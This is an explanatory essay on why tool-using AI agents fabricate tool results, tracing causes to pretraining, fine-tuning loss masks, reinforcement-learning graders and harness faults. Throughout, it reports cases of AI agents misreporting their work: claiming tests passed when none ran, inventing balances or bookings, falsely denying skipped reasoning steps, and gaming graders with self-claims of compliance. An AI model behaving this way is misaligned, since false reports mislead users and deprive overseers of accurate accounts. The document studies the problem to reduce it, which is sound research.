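# Comparing model checkpoints and training stages to trace agent fabrication

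## Fabricated tool results and the training stages behind an agent

An AI agent is a language model that can act through tools such as a command line, a web browser or a calendar. The model chooses a tool, the software around the model runs it, and at the end the model tells the user what it did. Sometimes the agent falsely reports test results or bookings that it never obtained. Researchers usually classify this as "hallucination", though "fabrication" is a more specific term. It is still an open question which part of building an agent causes fabrication.

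In a constructed example, a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug and run the tests. The agent edits a file and starts the test program. The program crashes before the first test, and the agent gets back empty output. It then writes, "I fixed the bug and ran the test suite. All 14 tests passed." No test ran, and the number 14 appears nowhere in the log.

An agent fabricates when it says it took an action or obtained a tool result but the log of the run shows that it did not. A tool result is the text that a tool returns to the model after a call, such as program output or a search page. The log contains every call that the surrounding software executed and everything that came back. Fabrication can be identified by comparing the agent's statement with the log, without a theory of what the model knew or intended, so the definition leaves open whether fabrication is a kind of lying.

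Published measures often define fabrication differently. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) deliberately broke tools in 2,100 runs of four agents and compared each final answer with the true one. In one of their examples, a truncated read returned only half the rows, and the agent gave total revenue "across all rows" as 32,000 instead of 48,750. They count this as fabrication. Under the definition above, it is a mistake about missing data, because the numbers the agent added up came from the tool. They counted fabrication in between 5.5% and 25.9% of runs, depending on the model, but the stricter definition would exclude some of those runs.

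### Three forms of fabrication

The 14 passing tests are an invented tool result. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev et al., 2026) presents a benchmark for this kind of fabrication. The model has to call a tool for a value it can't otherwise know, such as a bank balance, and the tool returns nothing usable. An honest answer reports the failure instead of inventing a balance such as $4,182.30. Under an ordinary deployment prompt, 14.10% of responses from Google's gemini-2.5-flash were labeled dishonest. The label covers inventing a value, passing on a corrupted value as fact, and declining with a made-up excuse.

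The dishonest rate in that experiment depended almost entirely on whether the tool reported its failure. Under the deployment prompt, the rate was zero when the response carried an error status. When the status was "ok", it was 45.3% if the tool had blacked out the value and 8.1% if the result was empty. The crashed test program in the example gave no error message, and a plain one would have made the false report much less likely, though it might not have ruled it out. Kaynar and colleagues found fabrication in 15.3% of runs where the operating system explicitly denied permission to a file. Their tasks leave other routes to the answer, and an agent that takes one can return a wrong answer, which may explain part of the difference.

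An agent can also claim an action it never took, even when no tool has failed. *ToolHACE* (2026), a dataset for detecting false statements in tool-based answers, uses the label "Missing Tool" for cases where a model claims to have booked a reservation or sent a message, but no such tool exists or the model never called it. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that wrote in an email that a handbook was attached, although its call to the mail tool included no attachment.

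In a worse case from the same evaluation, an agent took real actions based on a false observation. While handling a travel booking, it clicked on a page element and said it could see the reservation details, but it had not taken the snapshot that would have shown it the page. It then created two real Google Calendar events with a reservation number, flight numbers and a "confirmed" status. Anyone reading the calendar afterwards would find what looked like independent evidence of a booking.

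The remaining form is a call to a tool that does not exist. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) gives two examples, an invented name (wipe_disk) and a name close to a real one (read_files). This form is the easiest to catch because software can check the name against the list of available tools and reject the call before anything runs. The call itself is not a false claim about the past, but the model makes one when it continues as though the tool had returned a result.

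The AI company Anthropic tested Claude models by asking them to run code, read a file or query a database with no such tool connected. It described the results in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its published report on that model's testing. Earlier Claude models frequently wrote both a tool call and its output, as if a shell or database had returned it. Claude Mythos Preview consistently replied that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative, such as a command the user could run.

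### How a tool-using agent works

A language model reads text and produces more text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It cannot run programs itself, so software called the harness does this for it, passing on the model's tool calls and returning the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model then outputs either a final message or a tool call, such as a command to list a directory. If it outputs a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. In Codex, the call and its result carry the same ID, so the log shows which result belongs to which call. The cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model outputs a final message to the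 user. Bolin's example of such a message is "I added the architecture.md you asked for."

The model generates that closing message like any other output. The harness does not compile it from the log, and nothing in the loop checks it against the log unless a developer adds a check. Sethi and colleagues write the response as *y* = M(*q*, *s*, *c*, *z*), where M is the model, *q* the query, *s* the system prompt, *c* the call and *z* the returned payload. The payload is one of four inputs. Training may have taught the model to keep *y* consistent with *z*, but the setup does not enforce this.

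The model can also write text in the format of a tool result. Anthropic's testers saw the earlier Claude models do this, and a person who reads only the conversation may mistake an invented result for a real one. Checking the harness's log is enough to tell them apart, because the log has no executed call that matches an invented result.

### How developers train the model

Making a model of this kind takes several stages, each of which adjusts the same set of numbers, the model's weights.

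Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model predicts the next token in passages from the web, books and code repositories, and training adjusts its weights to make the actual next token more probable. The resulting base model continues documents. Given the opening lines of a terminal session, it will write plausible further commands and outputs, even though no terminal is running the commands.

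Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same prediction task as pretraining, but trains the model to reproduce example responses. For agents, these can be complete runs with tool calls, tool results and a closing report. A setting called the loss mask determines which of those tokens the model learns to produce.

In preference optimization, a person or another model marks the better of two responses to the same request, and training makes that response more likely relative to the other. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the common method, does this by minimizing −log σ(β(Δ<sub>preferred</sub> − Δ<sub>rejected</sub>)). Here Δ is the increase in a response's log-probability relative to a frozen copy of the model from the start of this stage, σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that sets how sharply the loss responds to the gap between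 the two Δ values. The formula has no term for truth, so if the people or models comparing the responses prefer a confident report and cannot tell that it is false, training makes that report more likely.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks itself, and each complete attempt is called a rollout. A grader, which may be a program or another model, scores each rollout. Training then raises the probability of what the model wrote in high-scoring rollouts and lowers it in low-scoring ones. The tasks, tools, simulated users and grader together form the training environment. The score usually applies to the whole rollout, so training can raise the probability of a false closing sentence in an otherwise successful attempt.

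Laboratories mix and repeat these stages, and their public accounts can be brief. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes pretraining followed by "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning", and separately mentions that crowd workers help with preference selection. The blogger thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.5* reports that an earlier model was trained with a mixture of reinforcement learning from human feedback and from AI feedback.

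A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at one point in training. Developers save many, and Anthropic tested snapshots of Mythos 5.1 throughout post-training as well as the final model. Developers can also start new training runs from a checkpoint. To test whether Claude Mythos Preview's written reasoning carried hidden information, Anthropic fine-tuned two copies of the base model on 9,000 mathematics transcripts from the reinforcement learning of a later checkpoint, one with the original reasoning and the other with a paraphrase that would have erased most hidden signals. The two resulting models performed about equally well. A study of fabrication could use the same design, training two models from the same weights with one difference and comparing the results.

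### One false sentence, several possible causes

A false report that "all 14 tests passed" could come from any of these training stages or from the agent's setup, and its wording would be the same in each case. Pretraining text contains many change notes that report a fix together with passing tests. Fine-tuning may have included an example run that ended with a success report its visible tool results did not support. A reinforcement-learning grader may have rewarded such reports. It is also possible that training left no particular habit, and the model filled a gap because the harness hid an error and the prompt required an answer.

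In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) examined 13 agents on simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. Depending on the model, the agents reported tool results without executing any call in 0% to 42.5% of traces. He attributes this largely to the harness, which gave priority to any line marked as a final answer and did not cut the model off after a tool call. When a model wrote a call and a final answer in one go, the episode ended without running the call. The transcript could therefore mislead a reader, because it showed a sensible call followed by a confident answer.

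Human readers did miss some fabrications. Three annotators judged a sample of traces against short task descriptions, without seeing the tools' true output. Their majority verdict disagreed with Gurram's automatic check on 18 traces, and in eight of those the agent had run no tool and described a plausible result. The harness cannot be the only cause, because all 13 models ran in the same loop and their rates differed greatly. Something in the models, presumably in their training, also affects how often the rule leads to fabrication.

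The repair depends on the cause. Bad example runs need to be filtered or rewritten. A faulty grader needs to be replaced. If a laboratory cleans up its examples but keeps the faulty grader, reinforcement learning will probably bring the behavior back. A harness that drops calls needs a small code change and no training.

Anthropic's work on a related fault shows how finding the cause of a behavior helps developers address it. During the reinforcement learning of Mythos 5.1, some computer-use environments accidentally rewarded the model for guessing login credentials, and related cheating spread to environments outside the training set. Anthropic traced the behavior to particular environments, so it could audit that whole group and remove the affected ones from future runs. The Mythos 5.1 system card also reports that the model falsely claims to have completed a task less often than previous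 models, but the lower rate alone does not show which change in training caused it.

A successful repair does not always reveal the cause, either. Sethi and colleagues cut the dishonest rate from 14.10% to 0.87% without any training, by adding one sentence to the prompt that required the model to declare the retrieval "OK" or "FAILED" before answering. This does not show that the original prompt caused the problem, because an instruction can suppress a habit that training created, and a neutral prompt with no instruction about tool output still gave a rate of 10.17%. The added sentence also has to be in the prompt wherever the model runs, but none of the nine agent frameworks they audited includes instructions for what to do when a tool fails.

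Existing classifications of agent errors are of limited help in tracing fabrication to a training stage. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) sorts errors by the part of the agent where they arise, such as reasoning, execution or memory. It defines "execution hallucinations" as claims to have completed steps that the agent did not perform, which is close to fabrication as defined here. But a developer who knows that a false test report is an execution error still does not know which training stage to change.

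There are three main explanations for why agents fabricate tool results. On the imitation view, the model reproduces a pattern from its training text, in which reports of success routinely follow work. On the reward view, reinforcement learning encourages fabrication, because a grader without access to the run may score a false success above an honest failure. On the deployment view, fabrication comes mainly from the agent's situation, such as a missing tool, a silent failure or a prompt that demands an answer. These can all be partly true of one model, and Gurram's results suggest that the harness and the model often act together.

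Researchers could distinguish the possible causes in four ways. They can give the same test to checkpoints from successive training stages and see where fabrication rises. They can compare a model trained with tools to a chat-only variant of the same base. They can retrain with one part of the environment changed, such as using a grader that reads the log, and hold the rest fixed. They can also use the training data to estimate which examples or rollouts made false reports more likely. Much of this requires weights, environments and data that laboratories do not release. When the research group Transluce found that OpenAI's o3 claimed to have run code that it had no tool to run, the group had to reason about the causes from the model's outputs.

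## The view that agents learn fabrication by imitation

The imitation view holds that copying patterns in text is enough to explain most fabrication, even if training never rewards a false report. On this view, the model writes "14 passed" because such text follows test commands in its training data, and it writes a confident report because such reports follow test output.

The view relies on several mechanisms, in pretraining and in the examples developers use for fine-tuning. Each is plausible, but much of the evidence is indirect.

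### Continuing the transcript

A base model continues a transcript, so it will write a command's output as well as the command. To prevent this, either software must stop generation before the output begins, or later training must teach the model to stop itself.

*Search-R1* (2025) describes a method for training models to use a search engine. The prompt contains instructions to write each query between two search tags and says that the results will appear between two information tags. The software samples tokens one at a time and stops when the model closes the search tag. It then runs the query, inserts the retrieved Wikipedia passages between information tags, and lets the model continue. If the software didn't stop there, the model could open the information tag and write the passages itself, since the prompt already describes what comes next.

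Gurram's loop had no such break. The earlier Claude models that invented tool output were in a similar position, because no tool was connected, so no software would intercept the call.

One objection to this view is that later training can evidently suppress the habit of inventing results. Developers train assistants to end their turn after a tool call, and Claude Mythos Preview consistently declined when it lacked the tool, although it too began as a base model. Pretraining is therefore a better explanation of why invented results look so realistic than of why a finished assistant invents them at all.

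### What the loss mask covers

Supervised fine-tuning on agent runs could strengthen the habit directly. A recorded run mixes tokens that the model should learn to write with tokens that came from a tool, and the loss mask separates them. The training loss is

L = −Σ<sub>t</sub> m<sub>t</sub> log p(x<sub>t</sub> | x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>t−1</sub>)

where x<sub>t</sub> is the token at position t, p is the probability the model gives it after reading the earlier tokens, and m<sub>t</sub> is 1 if the token counts towards the loss and 0 if it doesn't.

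In a short example run, an agent starts a test program, receives "12 passed, 2 failed" and reports "Two tests fail." In the table, each piece of the run counts as one token, the probabilities are made up, and the logarithms are natural.

| Piece of the run | Written by | p | −log p | m<sub>t</sub> with mask | m<sub>t</sub> without mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to the test program | Model | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1 | 1 |
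| "12 passed," | Tool | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0 | 1 |
| "2 failed" | Tool | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0 | 1 |
| "Two tests fail." | Model | 0.80 | 0.22 | 1 | 1 |
| Total loss | | | | 0.92 | 7.13 |

Without the mask, the tool result makes up 87% of the loss and also has the strongest training signal. For each token, the gradient on the model's raw score for the correct choice has size m<sub>t</sub>(1 − p), which is 0.98 for "12 passed," 0.50 for the call and 0.20 for the report. The model cannot work out the number 12 from the command, but it can learn that text of this form follows a test command, which is enough for it to invent a result later.

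With the mask on, the model still reads the tool result and learns to write a report that fits it. Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026), in *RETOOLSQL*, use this kind of mask when training a model to query databases, and warn that without it the model would learn to predict the returned rows and memorize database contents. *Can Compact Language Models Search Like Agents?* (2025) gives a similar reason for masking retrieved text, namely that training on it encourages the model to generate external content. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, makes the same point about supervised fine-tuning. These are practitioners' reasons for a design choice and don't establish how large the effect is.

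Masking also gives only limited protection. Setting m<sub>t</sub> to 0 for the tokens of a result avoids training the model to write that result, but it does not train the model not to, so a tendency acquired in pretraining can remain. The closing report still counts towards the loss. If an example run ends with "All tests pass" after a result of "2 failed", training will teach the model that false sentence even when the masking is correct.

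Masking can also fail in reinforcement learning, where the mask depends on who wrote each token. *Search-R1* gives retrieved tokens a mask value of 0 and model-generated tokens a value of 1. If a model writes its own search result during a rollout, this kind of mask treats the invented text as the model's work, and a high score for the rollout would make the invention more likely. The mask works as intended only if the software also stops the model after each call.

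The choice of which tokens to mask during training can drastically change an agent's tool use. *Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns* (2026) reports experiments in distillation, where a student model learns from a teacher's feedback. Removing the loss from only the tags around each tool call left 4,424 of 15,441 complete calls (29%) with invalid formatting. Removing it from the whole call as well as the tags left 33 of 11,905 (0.3%) with invalid formatting. A different mask, which removed all negative feedback, led the student to name nonexistent tools in 7,531 of 8,573 valid calls. None of these masks concerned tool results.

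### What happened when researchers removed the mask

In *Agent models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained a model on unmasked search results to avoid paying for large numbers of real searches during reinforcement learning. Their supervised training first masks the search results, so that the model learns when and how to search. A later sub-stage removes the mask, so that the model also learns to predict what a search would return. The model then writes its own search results in the first part of reinforcement learning and practices with the real search engine only afterwards.

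The design assumes that unmasked training can teach a model to write usable tool results. Outside that training setup, the same skill would produce fabrication. The model would not necessarily pass off its own results as real once deployed, though, because the final phase trains it on genuine ones. This could be checked by giving the checkpoints from before and after the unmasked sub-stage a no-tool probe, which is a request that needs a tool the model lacks.

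In *Tool-Star*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model to use search and a Python interpreter together, and masked the results of both. When they removed the mask during reinforcement learning, the reward quickly fell to −1 and stayed there, and the model showed what they call persistent "strategy hacking".

That collapse indicates malformed output, not a fabrication rate. Their scoring rule gives a response −1 if its format is bad, 0 if the format is correct but the answer is wrong, and a positive score if the answer is also right, with a bonus of 0.1 for using both tools. A correctly formatted response with an invented tool result would therefore score 0 if its answer was wrong and above 0 if its answer happened to be right. The model may have been inventing tool results as it collapsed, but the reward curve cannot show whether it was.

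Dong and colleagues also say that, unlike in their own experiments, the choice of masking did not lead to this kind of hacking in the earlier single-tool work by Zhang and colleagues. They suggest that feedback from several tools may make training less stable.

*Search-R1* offers some support for that suggestion. It trained a seven-billion-parameter model with one search tool, and removing the mask lowered the model's average accuracy on seven question-answering datasets from 0.431 to 0.343. Accuracy fell on every dataset, but training did not collapse. However, the two studies differed in more than the number of tools. *Search-R1* also used a larger model, a different learning algorithm and a penalty for drifting from the starting model, while Dong and colleagues set that penalty to zero.

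Another reason not to read these experiments as tests of supervised imitation is that reinforcement learning uses unmasked tokens differently. Supervised fine-tuning makes every unmasked token more likely, but reinforcement learning also makes the tokens in low-scoring rollouts less likely. Without the mask, those tokens include some real tool results. Making them less likely could destabilize training without teaching the model to invent anything.

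To test the imitation view, researchers would need to measure the fabrication rate with and without the tool-result mask, keeping everything else equal. *Search-R1* measured accuracy instead, and Dong and colleagues plotted reward. *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents* (Ouajdi, Papotti and colleagues, 2026) comes closer by comparing tool behavior, including calls to tools that don't exist, under two supervised masks. But those masks differ in whether the model trains on reasoning text, not in whether it trains on tool results. For now, the claim that unmasked tool results cause fabrication rests on the mathematics of the loss and on practitioners' experience.

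### Examples that claim more than the model can know

Even when developers mask every tool result, they can still teach a model to fabricate through the answers they train it to copy. The first evidence for this came from ordinary factual questions. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) sorted question-answer pairs by whether the model already knew the answer, then varied how many unknown ones they used in fine-tuning. The model learned the unknown facts slowly, and as it learned them, it gave more wrong answers to questions it could previously answer.

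One interpretation is that, along with the new facts, the model learned to answer questions in general whether or not it had grounds to. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, found that a model's responses to unfamiliar questions tend to resemble the responses attached to unfamiliar examples in fine-tuning. When those examples expressed uncertainty, the model learned to express uncertainty too. This suggests that developers can change the behavior by rewriting the unfamiliar examples.

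In an agent's training data, the equivalent of an unknown fact is a statement that nothing in the visible run supports. Suppose a developer shortens a long example by cutting out a page of test output but keeps the final line, "All 14 tests passed." The line was accurate, but a model trained on the shortened example learns to state a test count without any test output to base it on.

Some published pipelines deliberately create a milder form of this mismatch. *FaithEyes* (2026) trains a model to judge whether an image produced by a tool is helpful. To make the written judgments match the known labels, the developers put the correct verdict in the prompt as a hint and require a reason that does not mention it. The resulting training example misrepresents where the verdict came from, presenting it as the product of inspection when the prompt had supplied it. This does not fabricate a tool result,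 and there is no evidence that it makes the model invent one.

The same developers are careful elsewhere about what the model imitates. They mask all tool observations in supervised fine-tuning. They also mask the first call in examples where a deliberately wrong attempt precedes a correct one, because the model might otherwise learn to make the mistake first.

Ouajdi and colleagues reduce the mismatch by executing a sequence of tool calls first, discarding sequences that fail, and then writing a request and an answer that fit the results. Many other pipelines start with a plausible user request and ask a model to write a solution, which may need a tool or data that does not exist. The examples from Ouajdi and colleagues' pipeline have answers based on real tool results, but they may include few honest reports of failure because the pipeline keeps only the runs that worked. An agent trained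 only on successful runs would have little to imitate when a tool returns nothing.

### Why accurate training text can still lead to invention

In the OpenAI paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that bad examples are not strictly necessary, because a base model will make false statements even if every sentence in its training text is true. They compare writing with the simpler task of deciding whether a given statement is valid. A model that never wrote errors could also be used to tell valid statements from invalid ones, since it would give the invalid ones almost no probability. But where no reliable pattern separates true statements from false ones, a model will classify them poorly. They prove that the error rate in generated text is at least roughly twice the misclassification rate, with some correction terms.

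Birthdays are the standard example. A person's name doesn't reveal their birthday, so a model can know the date only from having seen it. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the argument implies that a base model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The model has learned that a date belongs in that position and that many dates are plausible, so it produces one.

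A tool result that never arrived is a more extreme case. The current balance of a particular account, for example, appears nowhere in the training text, so the model can only invent a number or decline to give one. If transcripts in the training text nearly always show a result after a call, a model that matches those transcripts will usually invent a result when none arrives. The argument concerns factual statements in general, and applying it to tools is an inference.

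The theorem does not make fabrication inevitable in a finished assistant. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would never state a false birthday, though it would be a poor model of its training text. Later training could in principle teach a model to decline to answer at the right times. Kalai and colleagues therefore add a second argument for why this training falls short.

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, while declining scores 0, so guessing is never worse. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error. At a threshold of 75%, the deduction is 3 points, so a guess with a 50% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, and declining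 is better.

The pretraining half and the scoring half of the argument predict different things about agents. Accuracy scoring would almost never reward an invented bank balance, because a guess is almost never right. It would much more often reward an agent that makes a competent repair and claims the tests passed without running them, because they probably would have passed. So if agents often invent exact balances, as in the benchmark by Sethi and colleagues, the pretraining half is the better explanation. The scoring half is about incentives, which brings the argument close to the view that rewards cause fabrication. Someone who holds the imitation view can accept the pretraining half without the scoring half.

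### Learning from self-generated errors

After findings like Gekhman's, some researchers recommended training models on their own responses instead of on unfamiliar reference answers. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) show in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* that this is also risky. They trained six open models by reinforcement learning on factual questions, scoring only the final answer. In a typical problem case, the model's reasoning contains a false claim, such as Mount Everest being in Arizona, but the final answer is right. Because the whole response is rewarded, training also makes the false sentence more likely.

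To measure the effect, they extracted false facts from correctly answered rollouts and turned each into a multiple-choice question. They compared how often the model chose the false fact at checkpoints before and after the rollout that contained it. The rate rose by 4.83 percentage points on average. For false facts from questions outside the training set, which received no reward, it rose by 0.17 points. Both groups of facts came from the same models, so a general increase in the models' confidence is unlikely to explain the larger rise.

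Correcting a false fact later in the reasoning did not help. The researchers compared corrected and uncorrected false facts on one of the two datasets, and the scores differed by at most 0.18 points for any model. When the choices included "None of the above", the models became 7.23 points less likely to pick it after training had reinforced the false fact. A penalty for drifting from the starting model reduced memorization by only about half a point.

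These changes on multiple-choice tests are modest, and Atmakuru and Goyal caution that a model that picks a false fact from a list would not necessarily state it unprompted. But they also find that the probability of generating the false statements rises after the relevant update. The experiment covers false facts about the world and involves no tools. For an agent, the analogous case would be a rollout in which the model invents a search result, reaches the right answer anyway, and learns from the whole text.

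The finding only partly supports the imitation view. The model does learn to repeat text, including text it had already withdrawn, but it wrote that text itself and the reward selected for it. The grader correctly accepted the final answer but did not check the sentences leading up to it. This is a reward problem if the definition of a flawed reward is broad enough to include that omission, and pure imitation otherwise.

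### What the imitation view predicts

If imitation is the main cause, fabrication should be visible before reinforcement learning starts. A base model should write tool results itself when nothing stops it, and a supervised checkpoint should already make some false reports. Near-zero fabrication at the supervised checkpoint, followed by a sharp rise during reinforcement learning, would be strong evidence against the view.

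If two models are trained on the same runs but only one has tool results masked from the loss, they should differ mainly in how often they write tool results themselves. False claims such as "I sent the email" should differ less, because those sentences count towards the loss in both cases. Changing the training examples should affect both forms of fabrication. Replacing unsupported success reports with honest accounts of missing output should lower the fabrication rate even if the developer doesn't change the later rewards.

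The view also predicts fabrication in models that have had no reinforcement learning. Repairing a faulty grader should then leave in place the fabrication that was already present at the supervised checkpoint. But a grader that checks the log and penalizes false reports might remove that fabrication too, so the comparison has to include the rate before reinforcement learning.

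## The view that reinforcement learning rewards fabrication

The false facts that Atmakuru and Goyal tracked became more likely because they appeared in rollouts that scored well. On the reward view, most agent fabrication arises this way. An agent ends failed tasks in various ways, some honest and some not, and reinforcement learning makes the highest-scoring endings more common. The training examples don't need to contain false reports, because the ones the model occasionally produces itself are enough to start the process.

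### When a false report scores better

Suppose an agent has failed to run a test suite and now has to write its closing report. If it claims that the tests passed, the grader accepts the claim with probability p and gives a reward R, and otherwise gives nothing. If the agent admits the failure, it earns h. The expected reward for the false report is pR, so training favors fabrication when

pR > h

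Many graders give no reward for admitting failure (h = 0), so training favors a false report however rarely it passes. Kalai and colleagues describe the same incentive to guess in benchmarks. If an admission earns 0.3 (h = 0.3) and a report that passes earns 1 (R = 1), training favors a false report only if it passes more than 30% of the time.

A developer can also deduct c points whenever the grader catches a false report. The condition then becomes pR − (1 − p)c > h, and with c = 1 the false report in the same example has to pass more than 65% of the time to meet it. The condition therefore also predicts that a large enough penalty will make reinforcement learning reduce fabrication. The penalty has no effect if the grader never catches a false report, because p is then 1.

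Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement-learning method, makes this comparison within small groups. The model attempts the same task several times, and each rollout gets an advantage

A<sub>i</sub> = (r<sub>i</sub> − m) / s

where r<sub>i</sub> is the rollout's reward, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

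The following example uses invented numbers. The test program is broken, so none of the eight rollouts can succeed. Five rollouts report this, and three claim that the tests passed. The grader accepts two of those three claims, so p is about 0.67. An accepted claim earns 1 point and a rejected one earns 0, except in the last column, where a rejected claim earns −2.

| Closing report | Rollouts | Advantage, h = 0.2 | Advantage, h = 0.8 | Advantage, h = 0.2 with penalty |
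|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, accepted | 2 | +1.70 | +0.85 | +1.00 |
| False, rejected | 1 | −1.02 | −2.54 | −2.44 |
| Honest | 5 | −0.48 | +0.17 | +0.09 |
| Sum over the three false reports | | +2.39 | −0.85 | −0.43 |

With h = 0.2, the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.367. Each accepted claim has an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.367 = 1.70, so training reinforces it. The honest reports all fall below the mean, so training makes them less likely. Raising h to 0.8 or adding the penalty makes training favor honest reports overall, although the two accepted claims still get a positive advantage.

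Dividing by the standard deviation can shift the break-even point. If exactly one report in a group of eight is false, its advantage is √7 (about 2.65) when it scores above the honest reports and −√7 when it scores below them, however large the gap. A rare false report therefore has a positive average advantage if it passes more than half the time, even if h is only just below R or the penalty is severe. The simple condition holds for the versions of GRPO that omit the division.

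Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested a closely related condition without the division. In one of their tasks, a model judges whether a program is correct. The answer "correct" always earns b, because the grader does not check it. The answer "buggy" earns r only if the model supplies an input on which the program fails, which it does with probability p. On a buggy program, the honest answer is therefore riskier than the bluff, but honesty should survive when its expected reward is higher, that is, when pr > b.

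Across seven settings with small open models, no run above that threshold ended in a collapse of honesty. At the nearest payoffs below it where every run collapsed, at most 3% of answers were still honest. A simple classifier fitted to one model's internal activations before training could still tell true cases from false ones after a collapse, so the model had apparently learned to misreport a distinction it still represented.

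Some runs slightly below the threshold recovered because the model got better at proving its honest answers, which raised p during training. Training could likewise make false reports more convincing, which would also raise p. Reward could then favor fabrication later in a run even if it did not at the start.

### Graders that read only the final answer

In the simplest version of the reward view, agents learn to fabricate because the grader doesn't check what they did. *Dr.Credit* (2026) describes the usual setup for research agents, in which the agent searches and reads over many turns and a language model then scores only its final answer against a list of criteria. In this setup, an agent can earn credit for claiming to have checked a source it never opened.

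Such graders can be unreliable even on correctness. *Encouraging Good Processes Without the Need for Good Answers* (2025) compared a language model's grades with human labels that marked 925 answers from a planning agent as correct or incorrect. The model agreed with the human labels 65.3% of the time when it graded the final answer, and 74.6% of the time when it graded whether the agent's tool use was complete. The gap suggests that the record of the run contains information that the answer lacks, though neither figure measures fabrication.

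In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) observed that training rewarded a model for claiming to have done the work instead of doing it. They trained the model on science questions, with another language model as the judge. In one response to a request for a physics derivation, the model stated that the derivation was present, that the answer was at least 7,000 words long and that it met the criteria. This response received full marks, while one with actual formulas scored 0.648. After 600 training steps, 75.2% of responses contained claims about their own correctness or compliance. When the researchers told the judge to regrade these responses without giving credit for such claims alone, the average score over all responses fell from 0.830 to 0.404. The task involved no tools, but an agent could exploit the same weakness by claiming that "all tests passed".

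A grader can ignore the closing report without favoring fabrication. The benchmark tau2-bench tests customer-service agents by checking whether the environment reached the right final state, for example whether a refund exists. A false claim of a refund earns nothing, and neither does an honest admission of failure. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) sorted 1,730 failed runs on this benchmark by their closing messages. It found 616 false successes and 753 honest failures, with the rest ambiguous, and all of them received the same reward.

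When the reward does not depend on whether a model admits failure, training can make the model more or less honest. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on arithmetic puzzles in 20 separate runs, using the same procedure each time and rewarding only correct solutions. The starting model admitted 67.7% of its failures. After training, the rate ranged from 25.7% to 90.3%, with ten runs above the starting rate and ten below it. The share of puzzles solved varied much less, from 34% to 49%.

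Their experiments also suggest a less obvious way that training discourages honest reports. An admission of failure appears only in failed rollouts, which score below average whenever another rollout in the group succeeds, so training makes the admission less likely. A sentence like "all tests passed" also appears in successful rollouts, where it is true and training reinforces it. In three pairs of runs, shielding the text of the admission from the negative signal raised the admission rate by 19 percentage points on average. But large differences between runs remained, so the signal explains only part of what happened.

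### Faulty training environments

Even a sound grader can reward fabrication if another part of the environment is broken or unrealistic. Suppose a simulated booking service confirms every request without storing anything, and the grader checks for a confirmation number in the closing message. An agent that makes up a number then scores as well as one that uses the service, and does less work. OpenAI traced one model's use of a web tool as a calculator to a training bug of this general kind.

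A harness that drops tool calls would have a similar effect. In Gurram's evaluation, Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs under the faulty loop and in 93.5% under its native tool interface. Gurram tested finished models, but if a developer trained a model in such a loop, the model would never receive the results of the dropped calls and would earn a reward whenever a result it made up happened to be right.

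These faults are likely to affect fewer tasks than answer-only grading, which affects every task when used throughout training, because a broken tool directly affects only the tasks that use it. The habit of fabricating may still spread to other tasks, as the cheating that began in a few of Anthropic's computer-use environments did, but it should be strongest on requests that resemble the faulty environment.

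### Training a model to look compliant

In a third version of the reward view, fabrication comes from training a model to follow a written policy. Halstead and Westover make this argument about OpenAI's reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI trained these models with deliberative alignment, in which the model first learns from examples of reasoning about the policy. Then, during reinforcement learning, a reward model scores the model's answers for compliance with the relevant part of the policy, without seeing the chain of thought.

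Halstead and Westover gave o3-mini a short program that searches for the factors of 6,340,427. They told it to carry out every step exactly as written and then state whether it had skipped any. The number is 1861 × 3407, but the model almost always concluded that it was prime. In the clearest case, the summary of its reasoning showed that it made some quick checks, recognized that it had skipped steps, and decided to tell the user that it had not. This false claim is about reasoning steps and involves no tool. Another of their prompts is closer to tool fabrication because it asks the model to run a program and then certify that it did not just simulate it.

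In their explanation, a model that has taken a shortcut can start again, admit the shortcut, or falsely claim to have followed the instructions. They argue that the reward model will rate the false claim highest, all else being equal, because it cannot detect the shortcut. But if the answer is likely to be wrong, admitting uncertainty may reduce the penalty. Lying should therefore increase reward mainly when the model predicts that the full procedure would give the same answer as the shortcut.

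A detail of the o3-mini case fits this account. The program contained a comment implying that the number was prime. When Halstead and Westover removed the comment, the model still called the number prime but lied much less often about having searched exhaustively. The comment had apparently made the model more confident in its answer, which means a higher p in the condition above.

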